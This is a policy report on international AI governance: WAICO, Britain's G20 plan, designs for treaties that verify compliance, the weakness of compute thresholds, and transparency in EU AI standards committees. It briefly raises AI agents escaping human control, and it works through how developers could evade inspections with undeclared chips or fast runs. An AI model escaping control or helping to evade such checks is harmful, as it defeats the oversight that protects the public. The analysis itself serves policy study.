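China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where it will probably have its headquarters. (The Brussels Times dates its founding to 29 July, several days after the conference ended.)

Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to help countries develop their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor. They contrast it with exclusive clubs. At the Security Council, Fu criticised small groups that force countries to pick sides. The Irish Times took this as a reference to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June.

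In the consultations before Geneva, most governments asked for help with building AI, so WAICO has a natural appeal. Its value for frontier oversight is much less clear. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western members, few African ones and few high-level signatories, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

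Some participants worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together divide the world into two camps, which hasn't entirely happened yet. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement in September, despite the US government's hostility to global controls.

### Britain's G20 plan

British prime minister Andy Burnham did not sign the September statement because he preferred to work on safety standards through the G20, according to ChannelNews. Britain takes over the group's presidency in January 2027. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that he wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at their summit in Manchester that November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that humans must stay in control of it, and he has cited a recent surge in cyberattacks.

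Britain has some advantages as a host. It has the AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham has offered to the negotiations, and it is not competing with the United States and China to build the leading models. According to Libnanews, Downing Street also wants to discuss the benefits of AI, such as better treatments for cancer and dementia. That may help win over governments that care more about access to AI than about its risks.

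The G20 consists of 19 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, and its leaders normally make declarations by consensus. They can endorse an AI agreement in Manchester, but each country would then have to ratify any binding treaty through its own procedures. As president, Britain can set the agenda but not control the outcome. A host can also leave members out. In November 2025 Trump said he would not invite South Africa, which later signed the September statement, to the 2026 summit in Florida.

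British officials seem to have two plans. Burnham talks about a global agreement, but The National reports that the government wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and that he will outline his ideas in Florida later in December. Either a coalition or a G20 declaration could go ahead without the United States. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 even though the United States boycotted the summit and objected. But a text that the United States rejects would do little to restrain American developers. Even sympathetic governments may want different rules. After the November meeting on the Paris Call, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

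The G20 has achieved quick results when its members agreed. In April 2009 it threatened tax havens with sanctions, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties on sharing bank information. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that tax evaders mostly moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing it home. Data centres are harder to move than bank deposits, but AI developers can rent computing power abroad, so an AI agreement with many gaps could have a similar result.

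### How the channels compare

| Channel | Who takes part | How it decides | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Members write the reports; governments don't approve them | None |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and others | Discussion | None |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Very little; treaties bind only those that join |
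| Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind all UN members |
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Leaders choose whether to endorse a text | None |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Only what both accept; so far, a hotline |
| WAICO | 29 signatories in July 2026 | Under its founding agreement | At most, states that join |
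| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Normally consensus | None without a treaty or national laws |

The Security Council has the most power but is among the least likely to use it. The channels open to almost any country have no power over developers. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the other channels. Coordination would reduce duplication, but it can't create an obligation that the important governments don't want.

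### Should a small group move first?

The panel's figures on computing power are a good argument for negotiating in a small group. Two governments have authority over about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. If they agreed on a limit, it would cover most frontier development, and they could start without waiting for 191 others. Including every country would also give each one a chance to delay the negotiation or demand something in return.

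Small groups of countries have started successful agreements before. In 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. It could take effect only after countries that used at least two-thirds of the harmful chemicals had joined. Members then had to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the agreement, which gave outsiders a strong reason to join, and every UN member eventually did.

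The same two-thirds rule would give the United States a veto if it were applied to AI. All the other countries together have about 25% of the measured computing power, so no agreement among them could reach the threshold. The Montreal group included the United States and most of the other large producers, whereas a coalition of the willing on AI might include Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia but not the United States, which has authority over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

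Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, supports universal membership. He noted that the UN is the only top-level institution to which every country belongs, and suggested a framework convention on AI modelled on the one for climate change. In his view, collective action through an inclusive process protects shared interests best. Countries that had no say in a rule may see it as a way for rich countries to keep the best technology for themselves. They may also be the victims of an incident, as Australia was in the Medicare breach, and the hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia.

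The climate convention is a mixed precedent, however. Countries negotiated it in little more than a year, and nearly all of them joined, but it contained no binding limits on emissions. Those came in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified and which set no limits for China. Global emissions are now far higher than when countries signed the convention in 1992. An AI convention could likewise attract nearly every country but do little to slow the two largest developers.

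Which countries should join an agreement first depends on what it requires. A system for sharing incident warnings should be open to every country from the start, because an escaped AI agent can cause damage anywhere and a government gives up little by warning the victim. A limit on training or deployment needs the United States and China first. Universal membership would make such a limit fairer, but it wouldn't make up for the absence of either country.

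A coalition without them could still use access to its markets as leverage. If its members required the same tests and accepted each other's results, a developer would have one set of requirements to meet and could lose many customers by failing to meet them. This is probably the most useful thing Britain could achieve in Manchester if Washington refuses a wider agreement, and it would need national laws rather than a new UN institution. It would have less influence over models that American and Chinese companies keep for their own use, because the companies don't need access to the coalition's markets to use them internally.

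## Designs for an international body that can verify compliance

The leaders who signed the September call asked governments to explore an institution that could verify an agreement on frontier AI, but they didn't describe one. Researchers have drafted several designs since 2023, which differ mostly in how much trust in national governments they require. In the mildest, each government would inspect its own developers and an international body would check the government. In the strictest, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres.

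### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits countries' oversight of their airlines. Any country could join, and a small group could start without the rest. A country would earn its certificate by writing international minimum standards into its own law and showing that its regulator can enforce them.

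The standards might require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would have to describe the data and hardware to its regulator beforehand. Companies that train models on a large scale would also need a licence for the company itself. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third kind, and couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

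Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell them chips. Punishing a violator normally requires a political decision that each government would rather leave to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that failed to apply them would risk losing its own certificate. The drawback is that if one large market left, others could follow one after another.

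Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. Trager and colleagues support outside monitoring by quoting Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who doubted that people would trust a lift inspected by the building's owner. The same doubt applies to their main design, in which the American and Chinese governments would inspect some of their own most valuable companies.

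The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, because its designers expect military agreements to take longer. A country could therefore pass an IAIO audit while its army trained a model that met none of the standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that existing AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, also often exclude defence and national security.

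### Inspectors on the atomic-energy model

Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose own staff visit the sites, take measurements and install cameras and seals. If the agency's 35-member board finds a breach, it can refer the country to the UN Security Council. In an AI version, countries would declare large data centres and training runs, and international staff would check them. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar for superintelligence projects.

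*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a stricter draft treaty that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The treaty would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and create a new international organisation to monitor and enforce it.

International inspectors have less reason than a national regulator to protect a country's leading company. But the IAEA's last step, referring noncompliance to the UN Security Council, would work badly for AI because the United States and China could veto any action there.

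### Pausing development after a failed audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews rival designs and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would let companies keep developing more powerful models as long as they passed audits. Government AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and evaluate each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government responsible for the developer would have to make it pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

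It is unclear what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But governments must order a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. The British institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe, so applying the first standard strictly might stop every model above the threshold.

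Researchers disagree on which reading would be right. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other dangerous industries must. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and points out that a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices do better with the model. Such a trial would take time, so the treaty would need a rule on whether training may continue in the meantime. It would also need a way to settle disagreements between American and Chinese institutes.

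### A ban run by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a serious threat to human survival, wants to stop its development, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft text article by article. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what the leading models use today.

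To train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Members would also ban research that makes training much cheaper or AI chips more efficient.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Members would have to register these groups within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

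The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

Those vetoes could obstruct challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The council approves these visits and can act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, although no country has ever requested one. MIRI's draft partly compensates for the vetoes by letting both countries keep using their own intelligence services.

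After a breach, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt the forbidden project by other means, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### Building the most powerful models together

Scholefield and colleagues describe three proposals that would reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge would give the laboratory all projects above 10²³ operations and prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would have a "Multinational AGI Consortium" develop models above 10²⁴ operations. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would send projects to a joint laboratory when their risk exceeded a "tolerable" level, and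 prohibit them when the risk was "unacceptable".

CERN, the European physics laboratory, is an encouraging precedent for sharing expensive equipment, but its members have little to fear from each other's knowledge of particle physics. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer comparison. In it, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The leading AI developers' home countries would likewise have to decide when to give up their advantage.

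A joint laboratory would still need inspectors to check that nobody else was training a forbidden model. It could also make a dangerous model itself, so Scholefield and colleagues are right not to exempt such a laboratory from their treaty.

| Design | Who joins | What triggers scrutiny | Who inspects | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of governments | Any country; a small group can start | Training above 10²⁴ operations; large developers and data centres | National regulators, which the IAIO audits | A board of leading and other AI states, experts and civil society | Loss of certificate and trade restrictions |
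| Atomic-energy model | Countries that accept inspection | Declared sites and training runs, or signs of undeclared ones | International staff | A board of governments | Referral to the Security Council |
| Conditional treaty | The United States, China and others | Training above a threshold that institutes set | Safety institutes and private auditors; perhaps international inspectors | The institutes judge the risk | The developer's government orders a pause |
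| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Training above 10²² operations; more than 16 H100s; restricted research | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | A council with vetoes | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Joint development | Countries that share the laboratory | Any outside project above a computing or risk threshold | An international authority | Proposals differ | Proposals differ |

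### Why a computing threshold loses its meaning

Most of these designs base regulation on the amount of computing used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because chips are physical and can be counted. However, the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ operations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference.

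A training run takes time T = C ÷ (N × r), where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips and r is the number of operations each chip sustains per second. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's listed speed for 16-bit numbers. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips, the developer needs about 29 days and could start and finish the run between two quarterly inspections.

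Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If this continues, a capability that needs C operations now will need C ÷ 3ᵗ after t years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days |
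| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 1 day |

After two years, a developer needs only a ninth as much computing to train an equally capable model. If the threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, the developer can stay well below it while training the kind of model the rule was meant to cover. With just under 10²⁶ operations, it could match a model that would have needed almost 9 × 10²⁶ when the rule began.

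Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil want treaty members to review it at least once a year, but after a year it would be three times too high. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20%. These estimates assume steady progress, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A falling threshold would also eventually cover small companies and then ordinary computers.

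MIRI's main reason for restricting research is that better algorithms would let small, unmonitored clusters train capable models faster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days after two years of progress.

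A threshold for training compute can also miss later improvements. Developers can train a finished model further or let it use more computing power on each answer, and researchers disagree about whether to count this extra computing towards the threshold.

### What each verification method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | How mature it is | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing facilities | Where a government says its large groups of chips are | Ready to use; arms treaties have similar inventories | The list may be incomplete |
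| Chip registration | How many chips exist and who holds them | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is doing |
| Site inspection | Whether the chips match the register and how they are connected | Routine in other fields, new for AI data centres | Inspectors must know about the site and be able to enter |
| Examination of training records | Whether a declared run used the reported code, data and computing | Early research | Records can be false, and inspectors won't have any for a hidden run |
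| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared sites, such as buildings, power use and shipments | Mature for large sites | Small sites are hard to find, and other countries can't check secret evidence |
| Protected reporting by staff | Hidden projects, false records and intentions | Some national laws; no international channel for frontier AI | Someone has to know about the breach and dare to report it |

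Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally mechanisms built into chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip mechanisms able to resist a competent government would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then.

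Chip registration is easier because a few companies dominate the industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. However, China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

Existing chips are a harder problem, and registering a high percentage of them can be misleading. If a country owned a million chips like those in the example above and declared 99% of them, the 10,000 undeclared chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 289 days, or reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about three days. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that one with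 fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

Inspectors inside a data centre can make some kinds of cheating harder. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections at a site that is supposed to run existing models. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results with the records. A match would support the records for that sample, but it would not show that the records were complete.

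Employees can fill some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But a right to report violations does little for employees without protection from their own government. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison after revealing details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

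### How well the nuclear and aviation comparisons hold

The comparison with nuclear oversight works best for materials. Like enriched uranium, AI chips are expensive, and their production depends on equipment that few companies can make. As with nuclear technology, governments can also offer a country access to AI for peaceful uses in exchange for accepting inspection.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works less well for measurement. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount is stable, whereas better algorithms can cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI model by more than a factor of eight in two years. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can also be copied at almost no cost by anyone who obtains them, so inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run may be too late, even if they find every chip.

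An AI inspectorate would also differ from the IAEA in which countries it mainly inspects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mainly checks that others don't make them. Those five share an interest in keeping the group small. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the leading countries, which see each other as rivals.

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for that. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each side could watch the gates of a missile factory in the other's country for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray trucks but couldn't go inside the factory. However, they were looking for large missiles, whereas a forbidden training run can look much like permitted work from outside.

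IAEA inspectors also have a history of missing what countries didn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly. Member countries then created an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each country could choose whether to accept it.

Aviation audits rely on detailed standards drawn from decades of accident investigations, but the IAIO would have to begin with much weaker tests of what is safe. Other countries could also limit Thai airlines' flights after Thailand's bad audit, whereas a model can reach foreign users over the internet or as a downloaded copy without going through customs.

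The aviation treaty excludes military aircraft, just as the IAIO would exclude military AI. The exclusion is more tolerable for aircraft because a badly maintained fighter jet mostly endangers its crew and the people below it, whereas a military model that escaped human control could cause damage in many countries at once.

### Sovereignty, espionage and concentrated power

Certification intrudes least on national sovereignty, because national regulators would keep control of inspections and penalties. Scholefield and colleagues also leave enforcement to governments, while MIRI would give a foreign inspector a veto over training inside the country. The Trump administration has already rejected global control of AI and would be very unlikely to accept such a veto. Even countries that agree to inspections may reserve the right to refuse some of them. The American law that implements the Chemical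 Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and an AI treaty with the same exception could fail at the most important sites.

China has its own objections. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts, criticises export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum and proposes a system centred on the UN. Beijing could see a certificate that controls access to chips as another form of American export control. That suspicion would be easier to answer if American developers also lost access when the United States failed an audit.

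Espionage is a problem for every design in which foreigners see how a company trains its models. Trager and colleagues worry that international staff could learn algorithms and settings, or that hackers could steal the inspectors' files. Their main safeguard is to have national regulators deal with the companies, so that the IAIO sees less. This protects secrets but makes it easier to cheat on certification.

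MIRI's draft would give inspectors supervised access, log what they looked at and forbid them to remove data. The list of approved training methods should also help, since both governments would already know those methods. Inspectors can still remember what they read, though, and governments have misused inspections before. In 1999 American officials admitted that their spies had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. Automated checks that reveal only whether a run stayed within the rules would be much safer, but they aren't ready.

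The objection about concentrated power applies most strongly to a joint laboratory, which would own the most capable models, and to MIRI's draft, which would restrict research, monitor researchers' employment and move chips into facilities that governments can watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unregulated race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

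Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for a long time in exchange for much less protection. Control by several countries is also a weak safeguard when the council starts with only two. The draft's verification tools include a way for the council to switch off chips remotely when it can't verify compliance. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could together switch off Brazil's chips, but each could veto an order to switch off its own.

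## Who takes part, and how open the decisions are

Brazil would have no vote, at least at first, on the governing council in MIRI's draft, but it has one at ISO and IEC. However, voting on a finished text gives a country much less influence than having a few experts help write it.

### Which countries turn up

In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members for SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. Attendance is a better guide than membership to who does the work. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee for information technology. For its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed only 25 voting countries, apparently those that attended. The table sorts these countries by the World Bank's 2025 income groups.

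| Region | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 4 | 2 (China, India) | 0 |
| North America | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle East | 1 (Saudi Arabia) | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 2 (Nigeria, South Africa) | 0 |
| Latin America | 0 | 1 (Brazil) | 0 |

Four-fifths of the countries on the list were rich. Although the meeting was in Brazil, the only other Latin American country listed was Peru, as an observer. The list is only a rough guide to who votes on AI standards, because SC 42's membership isn't identical to that of its parent committee.

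ISO currently lists 28 non-voting liaisons for SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and many industry and technical associations.

Smaller groups have larger gaps.

| Group | Who is in it | Which regions are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia |
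| Seoul commitments | 20 companies from North America, Europe, East Asia and the Gulf | Africa, Latin America, South Asia |
| White House accord | Six American companies and President Trump | Everywhere else |
| September call for control | 20 countries at launch, over half of them European, and the European Commission | Latin America, South Asia |

No African companies are on the Seoul list, which is unsurprising because few companies anywhere train frontier models. The gaps in the institute network's membership matter more, because its members found that safeguards work better in some languages than in others. A country outside the network depends on others to test its languages.

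Many countries would also need help to take part effectively. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A government without people who can test models will struggle to improve a testing standard. The report is itself unbalanced, since its writing group is based in China and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent but no leading American developer. Readers can see this because the report lists contributors' names and organisations. CEN and CENELEC don't do this for the committee writing Europe's AI standards.

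### Two counts of the same committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of that committee, JTC 21. It found 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies (38%) and 24 represented consultancies (17%) (Euronews, 2025). Civil society made up 9%, and academics, public authorities and others made up the remaining 36% or so. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, so these four companies together had about as many members as civil society.

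The committee's list gives the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Anyone counting the experts by employer has to identify the employers from other sources and could get some wrong.

The European Commission answered with a different figure. It has no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because a self-employed consultant might be listed under a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second. Counting all 24 consultants as independents would put 62% of the members outside companies, but whether they should be counted that way depends on who pays them. Outsiders can't check the Commission's figure because the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

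CEN and CENELEC added a note to the Commission's reply but gave no count of their own. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and an ETUC-coordinated newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

### From a seat to a say in the text

Neither count measures influence, which depends on who has time to draft, money to travel and technical staff to consult. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for example, announced a four-day meeting of JTC 21 in Copenhagen. A large company can easily afford to send someone, but a small charity may have to drop other work to do so.

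The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, receives about €366,000 a year, according to the Commission. If an expert costs €100,000 a year, that pays for fewer than four people to cover every kind of standard that affects workers, while Microsoft had four people on one committee.

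But influence doesn't depend only on money and headcount. Small Business Standards, another of the four, leads the working group responsible for JTC 21's risk and quality management standards. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The environmental group ECOS mostly seems to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions, so it has less influence than its formal membership implies.

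Organisations can also miss out by joining late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active, which would have excluded an organisation that had only just found the money to take part.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

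The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with court rulings, including a 2016 judgment that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

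In its full reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered to follow JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. But it rejected the main demands, saying it held no documents on the experts' affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly. The second is a weak excuse, because five AI Office officials can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its files.

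The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know about them, since a Google engineer could keep drafting if their employer were disclosed.

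In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its role but that important issues remained. She wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, and by the time of the request the first of those standards had been in legal effect for six weeks.

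### Closed drafts and paid-for texts

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved. Their code of conduct also asks experts not to reveal who said something outside the official minutes without that person's consent. The public can first comment at the enquiry stage, when the drafters may have spent years on the text and be reluctant to reopen the main choices.

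The finished texts are usually for sale. ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs, a trivial amount for a developer, but a researcher who needs the dozen standards it refers to or depends on could spend a couple of thousand francs.

In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests.

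The Commission interprets the ruling to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law when the Official Journal cites it. The Journal has now cited EN 18286, the quality management standard (Arthur Cox), so by the Commission's reasoning anyone should be able to request its text. The ruling concerned requests for access, and standards bodies can still sell copies to people who don't make one.

The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so no overriding public interest requires their disclosure, and that it must refuse access if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho points out that the Court took no position on this. If the Commission is right, people can demand access to a rule only after it is finished, when they can no longer influence it.

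The Commission's proposed new law on standards would require more transparency and make certain standards cited in EU law free to read, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Standards bodies would need to replace some of the income they now get from selling these standards. Public money would be the safest source, because higher membership fees would make the bodies more dependent on the companies that can afford to pay them.

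### What capture would look like

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971. Capture doesn't require bribery. Suppose a weak testing standard saves five developers €100 million each and leaves 450 million Europeans with an expected loss of €2 each. The companies gain €500 million, while the public's expected loss is €900 million. Yet each developer has a good reason to send experts to every meeting, while a member of the public has little reason to read a hundred-page draft to save €2.

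Capture can also happen without anyone intending to bend the rules. It can happen when overseers depend on companies for information, hope to work for them one day, or spend so much time with company staff that they come to see the problem as the staff do.

A committee full of company experts is therefore a warning sign of capture, but not proof. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that a rule has moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. For JTC 21, such evidence might be a strict test that became optional in the next draft after several developers objected, with no technical reason for the change. If companies had objected just as strongly and lost, that would be evidence against capture.

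Some of the available evidence supports this. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the law's quality management requirement, although accepting it would have saved money for companies that already held a certificate. But the best evidence would be in the drafts, comments and minutes, which the public can't see. This confidentiality is also unfair to the companies, because an honest expert from Microsoft can't show that their comments made the standard stricter.

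Four civil society organisations have similarly alleged a conflict of interest in the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). This is only an allegation. Infostart's *EU* (2026) reports that his plan, published in November, recommends simpler rules and certification of AI models, among other ways to speed up the use of AI in industry. An adviser with no ties to any company could have recommended the same, so the plan doesn't show whether he has a conflict of interest.

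### Why developers need to be in the room

The Commission's argument that standards need industry expertise is strong. Someone who has never trained a frontier model may not know which logs exist, how long a test takes or how a developer could cheat. Without that knowledge, a committee could require tests that developers can't run or records they can easily fake. Companies are also the main users of the standards and are more likely to follow ones they understand.

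Wide participation can also slow a committee's work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained about latecomers who reopened settled questions, and Smith gives JTC 21's size as one reason for its delays. If a committee takes an extra year to hear everyone, companies may sell AI systems for that year without the standard.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI models took less than a year to write, even with a thousand or so participants, partly because its chairs could settle the text themselves. Wide participation seems to slow the work mostly when every participant can keep a question open. Outside evaluators and former employees of developers also have some of the relevant knowledge, and more of them could take part if somebody paid for their time.

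### Which remedies have evidence behind them

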